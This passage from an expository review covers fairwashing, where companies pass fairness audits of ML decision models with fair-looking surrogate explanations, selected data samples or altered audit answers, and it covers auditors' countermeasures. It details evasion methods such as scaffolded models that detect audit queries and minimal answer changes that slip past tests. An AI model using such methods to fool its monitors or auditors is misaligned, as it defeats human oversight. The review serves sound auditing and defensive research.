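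On the original group, logistic regressions (weighted sums converted into yes-or-no predictions) could have less than half the black box's unfairness and still reach a fidelity above 92% on Adult, 96% on the Portuguese bank data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on a set of Taiwanese credit card users. Surrogates fitted without any fairness constraint had only slightly higher fidelity. The reason is the p · G rule, by which a surrogate can halve a gap of 0.16, as on Adult, by disagreeing with the black box on at most 4% of people. The credit card models had gaps of only about 0.03, so halving them requires disagreement on less than 1% of people and proves little.

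On new people, the surrogates kept a similar balance of fidelity and apparent fairness. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that checking for a drop in fidelity would expose only a fraction of fairwashed surrogates, and that a company could reuse the same surrogate to justify later decisions. But an auditor who knows the real decisions for these people can still compare the surrogate's gap with the black box's. The two will differ if the surrogate looks as fair as before and the black box does not.

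They also asked whether a surrogate built for one black box would fit its replacement, as might happen when a company updates its model. In one example on Adult, a logistic regression agreed with the neural network it imitated on 95% of people, and with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. Transfer worked in many combinations, but not all. The Adult example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the surrogate only had to reduce unfairness slightly. Unfairness, measured as the difference between men and women in how often the model wrongly predicts a high income, was about 0.06 for all four black boxes, and the surrogate had to bring it down to 0.05. The four models also had nearly identical accuracy on the same data, so a surrogate that imitates one can be expected to imitate the others fairly well.

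### A test based on error rates

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, based a formal test on the direction of disagreements. In their scenario, people who suspect discrimination give an auditor their records and the decisions they received, and the auditor requires the company to supply a surrogate. She can query the surrogate but not the black box. Because these people supply the decisions, the company can't secretly change them.

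The test computes four rates for each group. Among people whom the black box approved, it takes the shares that the surrogate approves and refuses, and it does the same among people whom the black box refused. It then measures how far the two groups' rates differ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up

(rate in group 0) · log[(rate in group 0) / (rate in group 1)]

over the four rates. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the auditor declares the surrogate fairwashed. Surrogate A has the same error rates for men and women, so its divergence is 0. Surrogate B refuses 17% of the men whom the black box approved and none of the women, and dividing by zero makes its divergence infinite.

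The paper's theorem is compatible with such a test, though its wording and the paper's subtitle, *On The (Im)possibility of Fairwashing Detection*, could easily suggest otherwise. The theorem states that fairwashing can't be eliminated, with fairwashing defined as any amount by which the surrogate's gap falls short of the black box's. The proof relies mainly on the shrinkage seen in surrogate A. When an imperfect surrogate has equal error rates in both groups, its gap is smaller than the black box's even though nobody intended it. A smaller gap alone therefore doesn't prove bad faith, which is why Shamsabadi and colleagues compare error rates instead.

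The theorem is worded too strongly, because it attributes this shortfall to every surrogate of an unfair black box. A surrogate that wrongly refuses five men and five women and wrongly approves five of each has a fidelity of 90% and keeps the full 20-point gap. Its error rates differ slightly between the sexes, because five errors are a larger share of 40 people in one group than of 60 in the other, so its divergence is above 0 even though it hides none of the gap. The divergence measures unequal treatment by the surrogate, so it can't replace the formula for the hidden gap, which measures the concealment itself.

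In experiments on COMPAS, Adult and the Portuguese bank data, the divergence tended to rise as the surrogate's gap fell. In one case on COMPAS, halving the gap of a decision-tree surrogate quadrupled the divergence. The COMPAS averages over ten repetitions rose less, from between 0.10 and 0.17 at a setting called 5% fairwashing to between 0.16 and 0.26 at 50%, and individual repetitions varied widely. On the bank data, the divergence rose by no more than 0.007 for any combination of black box and surrogate, less than the ordinary variation between repetitions. A single threshold for all models would not work on the bank data.

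The researchers also considered a company that knows the test and looks for the fairest surrogate that stays below the threshold. One black box on COMPAS had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present a surrogate with no gap and pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107, so it could still hide half of the gap. At the stricter threshold, about half of the surrogates that hide very little could also fail the test, because logistic-regression surrogates of the same kind of black box averaged a divergence of 0.101 at the 5% setting.

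The test also assumes yes-or-no decisions, two groups, and equal approval rates as the standard of fairness. It needs both approved and refused people in each group. If only refused applicants complain, the auditor can't calculate how the surrogate treats people the black box approved, so half of the rates are missing.

She can replace a fixed threshold with a comparison. She trains many surrogates of the type the company chose on the same decisions, without any fairness constraint, and sees what divergence and gap they usually have. In their 2021 paper, Aïvodji and colleagues propose a related method for calculating the smallest and largest gap that a surrogate can have at a given fidelity. For logistic regressions, the range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS, so the Adult models would be easier to launder. If the range at 95% fidelity runs from almost nothing to the black box's full gap,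 she can infer nothing about the black box from the gap of the one surrogate the company selected. If that surrogate also lies at the very bottom of the range, the company should explain how it chose it.

### When a surrogate with near-perfect fidelity misleads

High fidelity limits the gap a surrogate can hide, which by the p · G rule is at most (1 − fidelity)/p. With equal groups and a fidelity of 98%, that is 4 percentage points. But a surrogate can reproduce every decision and still give the wrong reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with a pair like models A and B in the town where sex and job coincide. The black box uses the feature that people consider unacceptable, while the surrogate uses the other. More generally, a harmless-looking surrogate can mislead people when the remaining features are enough to reconstruct the forbidden one.

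Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such surrogates change people's minds. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked them which of 37 features a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted the model to exclude race and gender, and to consider earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then used data on about 32,000 defendants to build a model that relied on race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted it to consider. They made this "black box" a readable set of rules so that they could show it directly to some participants.

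In the main study, 41 of the students each saw one randomly chosen version and its fidelity, then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the participant saw | Race and gender | Features the students wanted | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
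| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani describe the difference between the model itself and surrogate 3 as a 9.8-fold increase in trust. The groups had only about ten people each, and 9.1% probably means one person out of eleven, so the multiple is very imprecise. A difference between roughly one in ten and nearly nine in ten is still too large to explain by chance. Each student saw only one version, so the study doesn't show anyone changing their mind. It also asked law students about a hypothetical deployment, and experienced auditors might be more suspicious.

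Differences in fidelity can't explain the result, since surrogate 2 had the highest fidelity of the three and almost nobody trusted the model after seeing it. The students' written reasons confirm that they mostly looked for race and gender, even though the instructions warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The features they wanted to see may have added some trust, but the difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two people.

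An auditor who asks whether an explanation looks sensible is using the test that the company can most easily pass. In the study, the researchers collected the students' expectations and then built them into the search for a surrogate. A company can learn an auditor's expectations from published guidance or earlier audits. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) cites another study in which people agreed more with an AI model when its explanations matched their own reasoning. An implausible rule, such as one that rewards past defaults, still deserves an inquiry, whoever supplied it.

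Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question the model instead of accepting one finished explanation. They gave the remaining six students an interactive tool that could, for example, describe the model's rules separately for defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish how well this works, and the quality of the answers is limited by the tool's access to the black box. Still, the auditor should choose the questions. She can require the company to fit a surrogate that includes the sensitive feature, then compare its fidelity with that of the surrogate that omits it. If their fidelity is equal, as it nearly was in the bail study, the comparison can't show whether the model uses race, and she has to test the model itself with believable altered records or matched pairs of real people.

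## Tying the explanation to the deployed model and its real data

An auditor who tests a model with matched pairs or altered records still depends on the company to return the model's real answers. The company usually knows that an audit is under way and can see every question. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows how few answers it may need to change to pass. If an auditor compares the approval rates of 200 men and 200 women, each changed answer moves one of the rates by half a percentage point, so a company that exceeds the permitted gap by one point can pass by changing two answers out of 400. As with a fair-looking surrogate, fewer changes are enough when one group is small. A PDP or a SHAP chart computed from edited answers is just as unreliable. Most research on this problem is about outcome gaps, not explanations,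 but both depend on the same rows and the same model, so many of the safeguards also apply to explanations.

### Drawing the sample independently

The auditor should start by drawing the rows at random herself, from a complete list of applicants. If the company chooses the rows, a supervisor with access to all the data can test whether the sample is representative. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studied how well such tests work. It measured fairness by the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower group's approval rate divided by the higher group's. Regulators often want a ratio of at least 0.8.

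Their simulated company had to submit 10% or 20% of its data and tried to raise the ratio in that sample without failing any of seven tests. The tests used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the Wasserstein distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar rows are within and across two datasets. Some tests compared whole rows, while others compared only outcomes, or only group membership and outcomes. The table gives the highest ratio that any manipulation reached undetected. The full dataset had 5,000 people for Adult and 20,000 for each of the others.

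| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| US census, employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| US census, income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| US census, mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| US census, public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| US census, travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
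| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The tests easily caught manipulations that altered people's characteristics. Computed on whole rows, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if the sample contains a row that the full data lacks, so it works as a membership check. Choosing or duplicating existing rows was more successful, and on three datasets it brought the ratio to 0.8 even with the larger sample. Two of those datasets started fairly close to 0.8. In the fraud data, only about 1% of cases were positive, so a sample of 2,000 would contain around 20 positives, and changing a few could greatly shift the ratio. The older selection method by Fukuchi and colleagues did worse, and on Adult only 5 of its 10,000 samples passed all seven tests.

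The simulated company could draw 100 samples at each setting and submit the best one that passed. A test that catches 95% of rigged samples does little to stop this, because about five of the 100 will pass and the company needs only one. Running seven tests also increases false alarms. If each test wrongly rejects 5% of honest samples and the tests are independent, about 30% of honest samples will fail at least one.

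Lafargue and colleagues recommend large samples, several kinds of test and, where possible, not letting the company choose the sample. A supervisor who holds all the data and decisions could skip the tests and calculate the ratio directly. The tests are more useful for a SHAP explanation, which may take too much computation to run on every row.

An independent sample is reliable only if the list it is drawn from is complete. A bank could omit applicants whom an online form turned away before the model scored them, so the auditor should compare the list with application numbers or other records that the bank can't edit. Even if the sample is perfect, the bank could still return false answers about the people in it.

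### Fixing the model and data before the questions are known

To prevent last-minute changes, the auditor can require the company to make a cryptographic commitment to its model and data. The company computes a short string from the files and publishes it. The string reveals nothing about the contents, but the company can't later produce different files that match it. If the company publishes the string on Monday and the auditor picks her rows at random on Tuesday, the company can't replace the model or delete inconvenient applicants' records in response to her choice.

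This works only if the auditor can later check the files, or a proof about them, against the published string. It also does not stop the company from committing to a sanitized or scaffolded model.

Godinot and colleagues hide the audit questions from the company. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidates, say 2,000 applicants. The company records a decision for every applicant and commits to the whole list. The auditor then looks up the decisions for 400 random applicants by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents a database's owner from seeing which entries someone reads. The auditor learns no more decisions than in an ordinary audit of 400 people, which protects the company's secrets, but the company has to choose any false answers without knowing which ones the auditor will read. The online part of one retrieval from a 1 GiB database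 took about 0.12 seconds.

The auditor also includes a few people whose real decisions she already knows. If the company has changed a share r of all the answers and can't recognise these k people, she catches it with probability

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

In the opening example, changing two answers out of 400 gives r = 0.5%. With five known cases, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the auditor would catch the company only about 2% of the time. The theorem in the paper suggests that hiding the questions helps her greatly. With 2,000 candidates in two equal groups, a company that wants a 95% chance of passing would need to change 219 answers, which raises her chance of catching it to 37%.

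But the theorem only gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, while the paper's abstract describes changes the company "must" make. If approval rates are near one half, a standard approximation for random samples gives about 84 changes, which the auditor would catch 16% of the time. The whole advantage comes from the safety margin the company needs because it can't predict the sample. A company willing to pass only half the time needs no margin, so it can change 10 answers out of 2,000, again 0.5%, and the known cases are no more likely to expose it than before.

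Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of detection on three datasets, assuming that the company wanted to hide half its gap. Hiding the questions often roughly doubled that chance. On HateDay, a collection of texts, the chance stayed very small even with 50 known cases, because the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates.

An auditor who wanted a PDP would also have to put the altered rows in the candidate set. The company wouldn't know which of those rows she would read, but a scaffolded model could still classify them as artificial.

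### Proving that LIME ran correctly

A commitment doesn't show that the company ran the explainer properly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the recipient that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data. The bank commits to its model's weights once. Each applicant then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that the explanation comes from the committed weights.

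The proof covers each step of LIME, showing that the bank generated the altered copies of the applicant's record at random, ran the committed model on all of them and fitted the simple model correctly. To stop the bank from trying different sets of random copies until one gives the result it wants, the system combines a secret number that the bank fixed in advance with one that the applicant sends. For the fitting step, the proof checks only that the result is within a small tolerance of the best possible fit, which takes less computation than repeating the fitting.

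With 300 altered copies, the bank took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof for a neural network. The proof took up 13 kilobytes, and the applicant could check it in 0.12 seconds. A variant of LIME that first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision took almost five minutes. The models were small, with two layers of 16 units in the neural networks and five or six trees in the random forests. Yadav and colleagues tested only versions of LIME. A PDP with 20 plotted values and 1,000 rows needs 20,000 model outputs, about 67 times as many as one of these explanations.

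A valid proof guarantees that the explanation was calculated correctly, but the model may still be unfair. If the bank commits to a scaffolded model that ignores race on LIME's altered copies, LIME gives race a weight of zero and the proof is still valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a company from training a model to produce harmless-looking explanations. They suggest adding a proof about the training process but did not build one. Even when a model isn't built to deceive, each LIME explanation covers only one case.

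The applicant is protected against a bank that decides with one model and explains with another, but only if everyone checks their proof against the same published commitment and the bank acts on the model's output. If a loan officer overrides the model, the proof doesn't explain the bank's actual decision.

### Checking whether the answers are believable

A company that changes its answers to close a gap may also make them less accurate. If comparable models correctly predict employment for 80% of people and the company's answers to the auditor are right for only 70%, the auditor has reason to suspect manipulation. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses an auditor who has her own correctly labelled data and rejects any model whose answers differ too much from those labels.

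She has to keep those data secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the company knows which sets of answers she would believe, and at least one of them shows no gap, it can always return that one. A public benchmark therefore gives no protection against a company that knows she is using it.

For a secret dataset, they derive the probability of detection by assuming that the honest model is always believable, that all believable sets of answers are equally likely, and that the company removes the gap with the smallest possible change. The probability depends on the number of questions and on the ratio δ/τ, where δ is the distance from the auditor's correct answers to the nearest set without a gap and τ is the greatest distance she will tolerate. She never detects the manipulation if the correct answers show no gap, since δ is then 0, and she always detects it if δ equals τ.

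The formula printed for the cases in between can give probabilities above 1, apparently because one term has the wrong sign. With the sign corrected, a ratio of 0.1 gives a detection rate of about 20% for 100 questions and 98% for 1,000.

The experiments, which used census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, were less encouraging. The sensitive features were race and gender respectively. Before accounting for detection by the auditor, the researchers found that manipulation could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, often the model's entire gap. They then set the limit on errors at the error rate of the best model they had trained and increased the number of questions from 100 to 5,000. The gap that a company could hide undetected shrank towards zero when the task was to predict whether a person was smiling, but it stayed above zero in the other three cases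 shown.

The difference arises because some tasks are harder to predict than others. A company can change its answers for borderline cases, where the model is wrong nearly half the time, and lose hardly any accuracy. The theorem assumes that all believable answers are equally likely, so it doesn't account for a company carefully choosing which answers to change. Lending adds another difficulty, since the correct answer would be whether each applicant repaid the loan, and nobody knows that for applicants the bank refused.

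### Comparing audit answers with decisions in use

The decisions that real people received are a better reference. An auditor can collect decision letters from applicants, submit the same applications through the audit interface and compare the results. If the company has changed 5% of its audit answers, 60 comparisons will reveal at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. This assumes that the company doesn't know whose letters the auditor has, that it hasn't updated the model since those decisions and that no employee overruled the model.

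*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in its setting, an auditor needs some outside source like this. An auditor who sees only the outputs of one official interface can't detect a manipulation that brings the answers within the legal limit, however many questions they ask, because the answers look the same as a fair model's.

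A second theorem concerns a company that fakes fairness by reversing refusals of the disadvantaged group. Once it reverses a large enough share, an auditor with one source wrongly concludes that it complies. The paper's formula for that share gives a negative number, but the correct figure can be calculated from the approval rates. If a model approves 50% of men and 12% of women, the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.24. To raise it to 0.8, the company must show approvals for 40% of women, which means reversing 28 of every 88 refusals, or 32%.

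The outside source may not match the audit interface exactly. In hiring, for instance, the interface might record gender while the auditor has only CVs and infers gender from first names. Some mismatches will then occur even if the company is honest. The auditor estimates how often her matching method fails and flags manipulation only if mismatches are significantly more frequent than that. According to the theorem behind this test, which assumes that mismatches are independent, detection improves as the matching method becomes more accurate and as the company changes a larger share of answers.

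On the Adult data, the researchers used a name-based method that was right 94.2% of the time and compared 127 cases, out of a budget of 750 queries. They report a 70% chance of detecting a company that had reversed 32% of its refusals of women. The 70% figure is too low to fit their own formula, which predicts about 43 mismatches from such a company and 7 from an honest one, a difference the test would almost always detect. The formula assumes that 32% of all answers were changed, but the company changes only refusals of women, so a real auditor may need more comparisons than the formula suggests.

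The auditor must also estimate the error rate of her matching method without the company's help. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that controls this estimate can exaggerate the expected errors enough to hide its manipulation.

Field comparisons have found differences between official sources and what users see. The same paper cites a comparison from the 2024 European Parliament elections that found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also mention inconsistencies in data that Meta gave to scientists through the Social Science One project. According to Godinot and colleagues, Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarization. Errors or ordinary updates can cause such differences, so the differences alone don't prove intent to deceive.

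A 2025 Reuters report, summarised by Godinot and colleagues, describes a more deliberate case. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in its public Ad Library. Instead of checking advertisements systematically, it repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators' searches therefore returned fewer fraudulent advertisements than they otherwise would have.

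These cases show that official interfaces can misrepresent what users receive, and the Reuters case suggests that a company may respond to the particular questions its regulators ask. None of the cases involves a PDP or a SHAP chart, so they don't document a company manipulating one in an audit.

### Repeating the audit after updates

A company can also answer every audit question honestly and switch models afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a past audit restricts the company's choice of new model. Their auditor records the original model's decisions for at most B people from a fixed dataset. The company can then switch only to a model that repeats those decisions, because the auditor could detect any other by asking the same questions again.

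Suppose the audited model approves 700 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women. To widen the gap, the company can approve the 300 refused men and refuse the 600 approved women, which gives it N = 900 decisions to change. If its models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions, it can always widen the gap by at least

(N − B) / (number of people in the larger group)

provided that B is smaller than N. With 600 audited people, the gap can grow from 10 percentage points to 40. Even this assumes an auditor who checks exactly the decisions that the company most wants to change. A random sample of 600 would protect only about 270 of them, and the gap could reach 73 points.

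A second theorem covers audits in which the sample must also show roughly the true gap. According to the theorem, with a tolerance of five points and subject to conditions on the budget, the company can add at least 70 points in this example. That appears to be wrong, because the auditor can choose a sample with equal numbers of men and women, for which the paper's own formula gives 55.5 points. Her best result can't be worse than that. Requiring a representative sample does restrict her choice of people, but by less than the theorem implies.

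These figures describe the worst case. A bank that approved every unaudited man and refused every unaudited woman would lose money and soon attract attention. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to logistic regression on COMPAS, it could hardly widen the gap once the auditor had checked about 50 people.

Simple models are easier to audit because the auditor can use each answer to infer decisions about other people. If a lender uses a single income threshold, and refuses someone who earns $30,000 but approves someone who earns $31,000, the auditor knows almost every other decision. She can't make such inferences about a model that can fit any pattern. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that for such models no way of choosing questions limits later manipulation better than random sampling does, even if the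 auditor knows what type of model the company uses and adapts her questions to earlier answers. The perfectly targeted auditor in the example above does better than random sampling only because she knows all the decisions before she picks whom to check and guards against a change in only one direction.

The result extends to models that can fit any pattern with a limited number of errors. In experiments on tabular data, Godinot and colleagues found that how easily a company could manipulate an audit was strongly related to its model's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a type of model can fit random labels. An auditor of a large neural network therefore can't expect well-chosen questions to make up for a small sample.

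The auditor should repeat the audit after each update, with new people and a new commitment. Even an honest update changes some old decisions, so the company no longer has to reproduce its earlier answers and the previous audit no longer restricts it. Repeating the audit works only if the company reports its updates or the auditor can detect them in real decisions.

The company can still use another model between scheduled audits. Surprise audits reduce this risk. If a biased model is in use on half of all days, five audits on random days will all miss it only about 3% of the time, provided the company can't switch models when an audit begins. Decision letters collected throughout the year cover the days between audits. Verma and colleagues leave repeated audits to future work, so their bounds apply only to a single audit.

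### Access to weights and training records

Godinot and colleagues hope that results like theirs will persuade regulators to demand more than the right to query a model. Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, takes a similar position. With a copy of the model's weights, an auditor can run any number of queries on her own computer, where the company can't see them or edit the answers. She can recompute the PDP or SHAP values and look for a separate component that recognises artificial rows. With the training records, she can retrain the model and investigate whether the company added a penalty that hides a feature from explanation methods.

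Even with this access, she may not find a scaffold. Its two parts might be easy to see in a program that calls a recogniser and then chooses between two models, but a single large network could combine them in millions of weights that nobody can read. She also needs evidence that her copy is the model in use. She can compare it with the commitment and resubmit real applications to see whether it reproduces the decisions people received.

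Companies have good reasons to resist giving auditors their model's weights, which may be a trade secret, and their training records, which contain personal information about customers. But Yadav and colleagues point out that confidentiality also helps a company swap models unnoticed. Supervised access on the company's premises would reduce the risk of leaks, though the auditor would have to trust the company's computers.

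Cryptography offers a compromise. Private retrieval reveals no more decisions than an ordinary audit, and zero-knowledge proofs keep the weights secret. Both require the company's cooperation, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe cryptographic audits as more intrusive and technically restrictive than their own approach, and say they have yet to be adopted. Secure hardware could run the model in a protected environment, but the auditor would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

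The access an auditor needs depends on the claim she is checking. She can measure the gap in outcomes from a representative set of real decisions, without seeing the model's weights. But a few hundred answers from an interface the company controls are far from enough to certify that the model never uses a person's sex.
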